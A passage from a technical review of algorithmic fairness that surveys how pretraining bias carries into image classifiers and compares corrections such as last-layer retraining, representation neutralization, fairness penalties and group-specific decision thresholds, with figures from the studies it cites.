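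Salience, or how easily a network learns the attribute compared with gender, also matters. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on faces where the attribute and gender always coincided, then tested it on all four combinations to see which it had learned better. Eyeglasses were very salient, and a slightly open mouth was much less so. If an attribute is hard to detect, a network that already recognises gender is more likely to rely on gender instead.

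In a regression on 22 observations, starting from the gender-trained network added more bias when the correlation was stronger (coefficient 2.19, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and when gender was more salient than the attribute (coefficient 1.30, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 2.34). Both effects were statistically significant, but the intervals were wide.

The number of task examples also matters. As it increased, the gender-trained and control networks converged to similar levels of bias, at about 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for eyebags. Earrings are more noticeable than eyebags and correlate less with gender. These thresholds are approximate, since earrings were still one of the four affected attributes at 1,024 pictures. A network trained from scratch was fairer than either pretrained one, but less accurate until the researchers used the full dataset of about 130,000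 pictures.

More data did not always help. In one experiment, Wang and Russakovsky selected photographs of everyday scenes in which the objects strongly predicted a person's gender. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference in bias between the gender-trained network and the control. The researchers suspect that the network kept relying on the correlation between objects and gender because it was so useful for the task.

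### Changing the correlation in the task data

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to reduce bias by changing the task data. They used publicly available networks, including MoCo, which learns from unlabeled images. The data for the eyebags task contained equal numbers of men and women, but women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. Classifiers built on MoCo were the most accurate but also the most biased, with far more false positives for men.

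The researchers raised the 20% figure in the training data, either by collecting different pictures or by reweighting the existing ones, and left the test data unchanged. They measured performance by AUROC.

| Women's share of training faces with eyebags | AUROC, different pictures | False positive gap | AUROC, reweighted pictures | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
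| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% with different pictures nearly halved the gap, while AUROC stayed the same. Reweighting needs no new data, but it had less effect. With only 128 training pictures, the data needed larger changes.

It is unclear from these results how much of the pretrained bias the new data removed, because a gap of −0.46 could come from the pretrained network, the skewed task data, or both. Changing the correlation reduces the total bias, which may be all an engineer needs, but the engineer must already know which correlation to change and have gender labels for the training pictures.

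Wang and Russakovsky found a similar pattern when pretraining left out one version of an object. They built tasks such as recognising light hair, which could be blond or brown, and compared networks that were each pretrained on only one of the two. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures, the network pretrained without a version scored 0.124 lower in AUROC on it than the network pretrained with it. With 1,024 pictures, the difference was 0.036. Raising the missing version's share of the positive fine-tuning examples from 10% to 30% closed the gap in 6 of 12 such tasks with 128 pictures and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

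Another experiment tested the recognition of household objects in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of photographs. The task data were 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on a more diverse collection. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20%, or only about 13 more pictures, raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%. The other network might also have improved with the extra pictures, so the choice of pretraining data may still have mattered.

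### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement to freezing, because they trained every layer while Salman and colleagues often froze all but the last. This fits the yellow-square results, where balanced data removed the effect completely only under full fine-tuning. It does not explain why a gender bias in the age experiment survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces, more than twice the number at which the effect on eyebags disappeared.

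The content of the task data probably matters as much as freezing. Wang and Russakovsky's task data always included both men and women, so training could correct how the network used gender. In many of Salman and colleagues' experiments, the task data never contained the square, the people or the chain pattern. The age experiment also differs in that its pretraining task was the same as its final task, so the network had already learned to link men with "old". The gender-trained network could recognise men but had not yet learned to link them with eyebags. An existing link may be harder to remove than a new one is to prevent.

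Together, the experiments suggest that task data are most likely to overwrite a pretrained bias under these conditions:

- The data include the feature behind the bias, in combinations that contradict the shortcut, such as cats with yellow squares.
- The feature is a poor predictor of the label in the task data.
- Training can change the layers that encode the feature, or the frozen layers already keep it separate from the useful information.
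- There are enough examples to learn the real signal, and more of them when that signal is harder to detect than the shortcut.

The age experiment shows that these conditions are not a guarantee, and they can also be hard to meet. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) notes that medical researchers commonly freeze the pretrained network, because full fine-tuning requires more computing power and can erase useful knowledge.

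Without a correction, full fine-tuning can also leave a large disparity. *FairSplit* (2026) fine-tuned a network to predict whether a person in a photograph was at least 30. Ordinary training produced a demographic parity gap of 23.0 points between men and women. Restricting the classifier to a fairer part of the embedding reduced the gap to 9.5 points and kept 97% of the original performance. A new linear head trained on that part for a related task also made fairer predictions than ordinary training did. The 23.0-point gap could have come from pretraining, the task data, or both.

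### Predicting whether balance will help

Collecting balanced data is expensive, so it is useful to know in advance whether balance will make a difference. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the task data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. A chest X-ray classifier was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on any. But a skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

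In the pretrained model, the distance between the two groups' embeddings for examples with the same label predicted these differences better than the group's share of the pretraining data or the model's accuracy on the group. Neither of those predicted them reliably. The distance used was total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

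Suppose this distance is at most ε for each label, and an engineer trains two heads on the same frozen features with different mixes of groups. For a given label, each head's accuracy on a group is within ε of its accuracy on everyone with that label. So if both heads have the same overall accuracy, averaged equally over the two labels, their accuracy on either group can differ by at most 2ε. This limit does not apply to full fine-tuning, which changes the features, but Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern there, with effects up to ten times as large.

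They also tested two large models, each pretrained on more than a million medical images. Balancing the task data by gender or race had little effect on accuracy, but balancing it by type of procedure or X-ray angle raised average accuracy across groups by about 3 percentage points. These results limit the case for rebalancing but do not contradict Wang and Russakovsky, who mainly changed how strongly gender predicted the label. A classifier may learn equally well from pictures of men and women and still use gender as a shortcut to predict the label.

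### CLIP models connected to a language model

Many newer systems combine a pretrained image model with a language model. The image model is often a version of CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, measured social bias in 29 CLIP models and chose ten with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model to answer questions about pictures and write captions. They trained only a small network between the two models.

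The researchers compared bias before and after this training in 28 ways, using different measures, tasks and protected attributes. The strongest rank correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and none was statistically significant. A CLIP model that worked better for one group did not consistently lead to a system that worked better for that group. But with only ten systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed moderate transfer of bias.

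Bias in CLIP also depended heavily on the test pictures. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures containing guitars. A model's overall score may therefore be a poor measure of its bias on the pictures used in a particular task.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that transfer was hard to find because the systems became alike. The connecting networks all had to translate CLIP's embeddings into a form that the same language model could use. To check this, they calculated each model's similarity score for every pair of pictures, then compared the scores between models. The average agreement rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after.

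This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The agreement was already high before training, and it reflects everything in the pictures, so small differences related to gender or skin tone could remain. Convergence also doesn't make the systems fair, because they could all share a bias from the language model or the common training data. The result is compatible with the yellow square surviving in frozen features. Salman and colleagues planted one known bias and compared the outcome with a control, while Ramos and colleagues looked for a trend among models that differed in many ways.

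### Evidence from 2026

Recent comparisons support the view that pretraining can introduce specific biases without making classifiers less fair in general. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, trained classifiers on seven image datasets, starting from ImageNet weights or from scratch. Pretraining generally raised accuracy, especially on small datasets, but it did not consistently widen or narrow the gaps between groups. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) tested cancer-image classifiers for bias by giving them only parts of the images. On one dataset, pretraining substantially increased the bias in only one of the network designs tested and reduced it in another, so most of the bias seemed to come from the dataset itself.

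Some systems are not trained on task data, which could otherwise overwrite a bias from pretraining. In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares a picture with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with wavy hair", and chooses the closest. Tan and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy in classifying wavy hair differed by 16.0 percentage points between men and women, compared with 6.8 points for a classifier trained on the task. In classifying ethnicity, however, CLIP had the smaller gender gap, at 0.3 points compared with 0.9, although it was less accurate overall.

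Without task data, the choice of pretraining data is especially important. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 zero-shot models. In one test, the models had to recognise types of car despite misleading backgrounds and nearby objects, and each model was scored on the combination it handled worst. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on a similarly large unfiltered one. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to filtering alone, but the two averages cover different model designs. When they compared models that differed only in their training data, those trained on larger and better-filtered datasets still tended to do better. The number of parameters had almost no correlation with performance on this test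 (0.05).

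## Retraining only the last layer

When Salman and colleagues froze the pretrained network, some of the yellow-square bias survived even balanced task data. That might suggest that a biased representation always needs correcting. Often it doesn't. A network can encode the right information alongside a misleading cue, and much of the harm then comes from the weight the head gives to each. An engineer can leave such a representation alone and refit only the head:

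1. Train the whole network on the task data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and collect a small set of new examples balanced across groups. A group here is a combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds photographed on land.
3. Discard the old head and fit a new one to the balanced set, usually by logistic regression.

### How the weights change

Suppose a head sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds using two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and it is right for 90% of pictures whatever the background. The second is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. In the training pictures, half of the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of the backgrounds match the bird.

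In this simple case, logistic regression gives each feature a weight equal to the log odds that it agrees with the label:

bird weight = log(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.2

background weight = log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9

A positive total means "waterbird". For a waterbird on land, the total is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 even when the bird feature is correct, so the head predicts "landbird". In a balanced set, the background matches the bird half the time, so its weight becomes log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

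| Head fitted to | Bird weight | Background weight | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, conflicting background | Accuracy on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 2.2 | 2.9 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Balanced set | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The features are the same in both rows. Average accuracy falls because the background really did help with most of the original pictures.

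### Results on four datasets

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the procedure on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. They first checked whether an ordinarily trained network had learned to recognise the birds. Its accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Much as in the example, the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

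They then refitted the last layer on Waterbirds and three other datasets. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. The MultiNLI task was to decide how two sentences relate, with words such as "never" as the cue for a contradiction. The CivilComments task was to detect toxic comments, with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims as the cue.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
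|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results are close to those of group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the entire network to do well on its worst group and needs group labels for all the training data. On CelebA, accuracy within each hair colour was at least 88.3% for both men and women. Their true positive rates and false positive rates could therefore each differ by at most 11.7 points, which limits the violation of equalized odds.

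Kirichenko and colleagues built small balanced sets by keeping every example of the rarest group in the validation data and drawing an equal number from each of the other groups. This gave 532 pictures for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the resulting last layers. Because each picture's representation had 2,048 numbers, far more than there were examples, they also used a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%.

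Retraining more layers from scratch on the same data lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, to 90.7% for the last block of layers and 35.6% for the whole network. A few hundred images are enough to correct the last layer but too few to learn a good representation.

The balanced examples should also be new to the network. On CivilComments, a last layer retrained on a balanced part of the original training data reached only 58.0% accuracy on the worst group. A network represents its training examples differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to training examples may not work well on new ones.

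### Averaging people from different groups

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, corrected the head without a balanced set. They paired examples that had the same label but came from different groups, averaged their frozen representations, and trained the head on the result. For the target, they softened the original network's predicted probabilities for the two examples to make them less confident, then averaged them.

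Let the first coordinate of a representation describe a person's qualifications and the second their gender. Averaging (0.8, 1) and (0.4, −1) gives (0.6, 0). The averaged training example contains no information about gender, so the head cannot use gender to fit the target.

However, averaging alone would not change the gender weight in a linear head that starts from its old weights, just as pictures without yellow squares left the weight on the square unchanged. The method therefore also penalises the head when its prediction changes as the mixture moves from equal shares towards one of the two people. A mixture of 90% and 10% gives (0.76, 0.8), and lowering the gender weight can bring the head's prediction closer to the one for the equal mixture, (0.6, 0). The penalty also penalises responses to the real difference in qualifications, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

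Du and colleagues usually retrained the last two layers, but also tried retraining only the last. In MEPS, a medical survey, the task was to predict high use of care, and the groups were white and non-white people. In CelebA, the task was to recognise wavy hair, and the groups were women and men. The parity ratio below divides one group's acceptance rate by the other's, so 1 is ideal. The odds gap adds the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates, so 0 is ideal.

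| Dataset | Layers corrected | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | None | 86.2% | 0.866 | −0.210 |
| MEPS | Last two | 83.9% | 0.964 | −0.099 |
| MEPS | Last only | 83.7% | 0.971 | −0.076 |
| CelebA | Last two | 66.8% | 0.836 | −0.290 |
| CelebA | Last only | 64.1% | 0.966 | −0.052 |

On both datasets, correcting only the last layer gave fairer results than correcting two layers, but accuracy was 0.2 points lower on MEPS and 2.7 points lower on CelebA. Both CelebA rows describe corrected models, so the rise in the parity ratio from 0.836 to 0.966 reflects the choice of layers, not the whole effect of the method. The odds gap can also make a model look fairer than it is, because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

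On a third dataset, about income, Du and colleagues compared the direction in the representation that indicated "male" with the direction the head used to predict a high income. The cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.272 to 0.075.

*Fairness via Adversarial Attribute Neighbourhood Robust Learning* (Qi, Ardeshir and colleagues, 2022) introduces a variant that keeps individual examples and gives more weight to those that closely resemble examples with the same label in another group.

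### Fairness penalties and overfitting

Another option is to add a fairness penalty to the training objective. For equalized odds, an engineer can minimise

classification loss + α · (false positive gap + false negative gap),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, started from a known problem with this approach. Earlier experiments on face recognition and medical diagnosis had found that large networks trained with such penalties looked fair on their training data but could be less fair than an uncorrected network on new data.

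One suspected reason is that a large network makes almost no errors on its training examples. The gaps between groups are then near zero on those examples, even if they are large on other data, so the penalty has little to correct. But applying the penalty to held-out data while fine-tuning the whole network did not solve the problem, because the network overfitted those data too. The whole network has enough adjustable weights to bend its decision boundary around individual examples until the measured gap closes, whereas the last layer alone can only separate examples with a flat boundary through fixed features.

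Mao and colleagues therefore froze the representation and trained a new last layer on balanced data with the penalty. When predicting hair colour in CelebA, all the last-layer methods were fairer on new pictures than a fully trained network with the same penalties, and combining balanced data with a penalty was the fairest. The penalty reduced accuracy somewhat.

They also checked whether the frozen network had learned about hair. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary CelebA pictures was 26.8%. They cut out the hair from other pictures, placed it on a grey background, and refitted the last layer on 428 of these images. Worst-group accuracy on the remaining hair-only images was 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for a network originally trained on balanced data. This is good evidence that the network had encoded hair colour despite the skewed data. It does not show how far the refitted layer would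 ignore gender in a picture that includes a face.

Szandala, Ezzeddine and colleagues (2025), in *Fair-FLIP*, adjusted the last layer of a deepfake detector without any retraining. For each feature, they calculated its average value in each ethnic group and the standard deviation of those averages, then rescaled the standard deviations to run from 0 to 1. If s is the result for a feature, its new weight is

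old weight × (1 + α − s).

With the chosen α of 0.25, the weight of the most stable feature rose by a quarter and that of the most variable feature fell by three-quarters. Accuracy fell from 87.31% to 87.08%, and the fairness measures improved by about 10% on average. The rule assumes that a feature that varies between groups is biased. If deepfakes were more common among pictures of one group, a feature that detected them perfectly would also vary between groups, and the method would reduce its weight.

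### When the representation mixes the signals

Refitting fails when the frozen layers have merged the two signals, as in the yellow-square example. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) describes how this can happen in an image network. Its test pictures contained an object to recognise and a handwritten digit correlated with the label. The network processed the two in different parts of the picture, but a late layer averaged each feature over the whole picture. If a filter responds equally to a truck at the bottom and a digit at the top, the average is the same for either. Refitting the last layer raised a score for reliance on the object from 69.9% to 81.6%, but the digit still had some influence. Adding a layer to the head helped only slightly.

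The network may also never have learned the useful feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, where the vehicle determined the label. When the digit always matched the label, the network relied on the digit alone. Retraining its last layer then worked about as well as retraining the last layer of a network that had only ever learned digits (61.4%, where guessing gives 50%). When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, a network with a retrained last layer recognised the vehicles almost as accurately as one trained without digits. A few counterexamples in the original training data can therefore determine whether the bias can be corrected later.

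Pretraining can also matter. Without it, the Waterbirds network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and refitting raised this only to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has far more training images, a network without pretraining reached 85.0% after refitting.

Retraining the last layer only partly removes some biases, even in a well-trained network. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

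### What the new data must contain

The balanced set must include examples where the cue and the label disagree. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) seemed to cast doubt on this when they found, in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, that refitting could help greatly without balancing the groups.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced most of that improvement to better group balance in the data used to refit the head. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training data and the refitting data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting clearly helped only when the refitting data was better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when the refitting data was worse balanced. Refitting had worked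 on Waterbirds because it used validation pictures, in which each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and on water.

The same happens in the bird example. If the background also matches the bird in 95% of the new pictures, logistic regression again gives the background a weight of 2.9. If pictures with a mismatched background are half as common as matching ones, the weight falls to log 2 ≈ 0.7, and the bird feature outweighs it.

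Exact balance isn't always best. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

### Where the group labels come from

Balanced sets may be small, but finding the rare examples to fill them takes work. CelebA's validation data contain 182 blond men among 19,867 pictures, and someone had to label the pictures by both hair colour and gender to find them.

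Some methods infer the groups instead. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refit the last layer with extra weight on examples the original network gets wrong. Within a class, the weight is proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Because the network tends to fail on examples where the cue points to the wrong class, this weighting balances the groups indirectly. The method could backfire when labels are biased, because a mislabelled example also looks like a mistake by the network.

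Du and colleagues likewise guessed each person's group from the confidence of a second, deliberately biased model, and the figures in their table come from these guesses. Using true group labels instead improved the fairness results by about 10% on average. Even random labels helped a little on MEPS, where the odds gap shrank from −0.210 to −0.163, because some of the random pairs combined people from different groups.

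All of these methods use groups, known or guessed, only while correcting the head. The new head receives the same representation as the old one, so nobody needs to record an applicant's gender or race at decision time, as they would for group-specific cut-offs. But unlike erasure methods, these methods leave the group information in the representation. Training another head on it with skewed data can bring the bias back, so each new task needs its own correction.

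## Adjusting decisions at the output: group-specific thresholds

An engineer who cannot retrain even the last layer can still change the cut-off. One classifier in *Bias in Bios* overlooked female surgeons more often than male ones. If a recruiter used its "surgeon" scores to draw up a shortlist, an engineer could lower the cut-off for women until the list included the same share of female surgeons as of male surgeons, without changing anything upstream.

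For tabular data, the evidence for group-specific thresholds is stronger than for most other corrections. If the scores are good enough, the result is provably close to the best possible fair classifier, and in a comparison of 11,000 models the method matched or beat every alternative.

### Choosing a cut-off for each group

Hardt and colleagues designed their method to use only a person's score R and group A. To set the cut-offs, an engineer needs a sample of people with scores, groups and true outcomes, and then follows these steps:

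1. For each group, calculate the false positive rate and true positive rate at every possible cut-off.
2. Plot each pair as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The points form the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic).
3. For equal opportunity, pick one point per group so that all the points are at the same height. For equalized odds, pick a single point that every group can reach.
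4. Among the choices that qualify, take the one with the lowest total cost, given the cost of each kind of error.

Suppose that a score works better for group A than for group B:

| False positive rate | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 88% | 65% |
| 40% | 95% | 80% |

Equal opportunity needs only one fixed cut-off per group. The engineer can set the cut-offs to accept 80% of the positives in each group, though this also means accepting 10% of the negatives in group A and 40% of those in group B.

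Equalized odds requires a larger sacrifice in performance. At a false positive rate of 10%, no cut-off gives group B a true positive rate above 50%, so the rate in group A has to fall from 80% to 50%. This harms group A without helping group B. A true positive rate of 80% in both groups is also possible, but the false positive rate would then be 40% in both. Every worthwhile option lies on the lower of the two curves. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) criticises the method because the corrected classifier performs no better than the original did on its worst-served group, and often performs worse.

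No single cut-off gives group A a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so the engineer has to make some decisions at random. Hardt and colleagues use two cut-offs, accepting everyone above the upper one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random in between. A cruder method gives the same rates by applying the usual cut-off to a random 57% of group A, then rejecting 39% and accepting 4% regardless of score. With either method, two people in the same group with the same score can receive different decisions.

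The lottery is unnecessary when the two curves coincide. This happens if the score separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups but is, say, ten points lower in group B. Cut-offs of 60 for group A and 50 for group B then achieve equalized odds exactly.

### What equal error rates cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender makes money on applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which makes lending to a defaulter 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as turning away someone who would repay.

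| Rule for setting cut-offs | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs that maximise profit | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity removed it and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores were most accurate for white people, and the lender could no longer benefit from that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

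The profit figures are illustrations, not estimates for a real lender. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account rather than default on a new loan because it made the difference between the two criteria easier to see. Default on any account is far more common (18% compared with about 2% at a typical cut-off).

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) presents the lender's lost profit under equalized odds as an advantage of the method. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, and reliable borrowers in that group are refused loans because of its mistakes. Under equalized odds, those mistakes reduce the lender's profit, so it gains by collecting better data on the group it predicts worst. The paper also recommends adjusting the cut-offs only when better features and more data are no longer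 an option.

### When a late correction is nearly optimal

Adjusting decisions at the output uses only a person's score and group. This loses no useful information if the score is R*, the true probability of a positive outcome given the input and the group, because the rest of the input then provides no further information about the outcome. Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting R* gives the best possible classifier that satisfies equalized odds or equal opportunity.

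Real scores only approximate R*. For a score R, the corrected classifier satisfies

expected loss ≤ expected loss of the best fair classifier + 2√2 · d(R, R*).

Among people in one group with the same true outcome, the share scoring above a given cut-off can differ between R and R*. The distance d is the largest such difference over all cut-offs, groups and outcomes. If d is 0.01 and the loss is the error rate, the corrected classifier's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair classifier.

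In a stacked pipeline, the same result applies with the frozen embedding as the input. If a head's scores are nearly the best possible given the embedding and group membership, adjusting each group's cut-off produces a classifier nearly as good as any fair head on that embedding. A better embedding might still allow a much better classifier.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly the method can fail when the scores are poor. In a version of its example with specific numbers, half of applicants are qualified. Group membership (1 or 0) agrees with qualification 95% of the time, and a test result agrees with it 90% of the time, with independent errors. A classifier that follows the test alone satisfies equalized odds and is wrong 10% of the time. A classifier trained only to minimise errors ignores the test and accepts everyone in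 group 1 and nobody in group 0.

If an engineer has only those decisions to work with, no correction can help. The decision and the group are the same information, so every rule that satisfies equalized odds is as bad as tossing a coin. The result is different if the engineer has the underlying probabilities:

| Group | Test | Probability of being qualified | Decision with one cut-off at 50% | Decision with cut-offs of 80% (group 1) and 20% (group 0) |
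|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 99.4% | Accept | Accept |
| 1 | Fail | 67.9% | Accept | Reject |
| 0 | Pass | 32.1% | Reject | Accept |
| 0 | Fail | 0.6% | Reject | Reject |

The separate cut-offs accept exactly the people who passed the test, so this classifier is as good as the best fair one. An engineer should therefore adjust scores before anyone converts them into yes-or-no decisions.

Adjusting the cut-offs can fail even when the scores are kept. In a second example from Woodworth and colleagues, the model is limited to a few features, or even one. It picks group membership because that is the best single predictor, so its score contains no information about the test. As in the first example, adjusting the cut-offs then gives a classifier no better than chance. A pretrained embedding that encoded people's gender but not their qualifications would cause the same failure, whatever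 classifier head was trained on it.

### Comparing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023) examined whether such failures occur with real data in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Since 2016, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on adjusted cut-offs by changing the data or the training. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors made many of these comparisons misleading.

Comparisons between group-specific thresholds and other fairness methods can mislead in two ways. First, they may hold the methods to different levels of strictness. Engineers usually set thresholds to equalise error rates across groups exactly, while most other methods leave a gap, which makes it easier to stay accurate. Second, the methods may start from different models, so a new method may look better only because it began with a more accurate classifier.

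To deal with the first problem, Cruz and Hardt calculated the best cut-offs for any permitted gap, not just a gap of zero. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points removed the need for a lottery.

They dealt with the second by reversing the fairness correction, which they call unprocessing. They took a model trained to be fair and chose the group cut-offs that made it as accurate as possible, however unequal the error rates became. Suppose a fairness-trained model is 79% accurate with an error-rate gap of 5 points, and an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 20, so neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises the first model's accuracy only to 80%, its scores are probably worse than the ordinary model's, and adjusting the ordinary model should give higher accuracy at any gap.

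The experiment covered 20 methods. Four were standard models: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 each combined one of these models with one of five fairness methods that act before or during training. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in total, using 50 settings for each method in each of 11 scenarios. They used six tabular datasets: five from US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and one from a medical survey of about 49,000 people. Race was the protected attribute throughout.

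In each scenario, they chose the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, without considering fairness. They then adjusted its cut-offs for a series of permitted gaps and compared the results with all the other models on new data. At every gap, the adjusted model matched or beat the rest, within the uncertainty of the estimates.

On three of the five census tasks, though, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from one of the other fairness methods. These methods can evidently improve the scores themselves, and adjusted cut-offs then make better use of them. One possible reason is that some of the methods used far more computing time than ordinary training. For example, one took about ten times as long to train as the gradient boosting model it was built on.

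Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. They suggest that the method did well because gradient boosting gets close to the ideal score R* on large tables. On the smaller medical survey, adjusted cut-offs again did at least as well as the alternatives, but the results were much less precise. The comparison also assumes that the decision-maker knows each person's race.

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) later found a similar advantage under harder conditions, with classifiers trained on artificial records that were generated with random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Corrections at the output tended to give a more stable balance between fairness and accuracy than corrections before or during training. These data were also tabular, so the results are little evidence about classifiers built on pretrained text or image models.

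### When adjusted cut-offs did harm

Adjusting the cut-offs doesn't always narrow the gap between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a widely used tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations covering areas such as criminal justice, lending, health and education. The main measure was the largest gap in acceptance rates between any two groups. The tool narrowed this gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap of more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points.

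The five failures among the large gaps are probably due more to how Narla ran the tests than to any weakness of the method. Four involved very small groups. The criminal-justice test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and only one Native American, so the acceptance rate for Native Americans could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

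The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. The tool had set its cut-offs using the same students the forest was trained on, and the forest classified all of them correctly. On new students, the gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla set the cut-offs using students outside the training data, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Mao and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied fairness penalties to a network's training data.

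The results for small gaps are weaker evidence. All four cases come from two lending datasets, and the largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law-school data. Counting those data only once changes the headline result from 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept.

One of Narla's successes is more worrying than the failures. A model predicting loan defaults flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction made the two rates almost equal, but only by raising the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when the real rate was 20%. An auditor who looked only at the gap between groups would have missed this increase. Some of the increase may have nothing to do with fairness, because the tool also began optimising the cut-offs for the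 average of accuracy on defaulters and on non-defaulters, instead of overall accuracy. Narla did not test the two changes separately.

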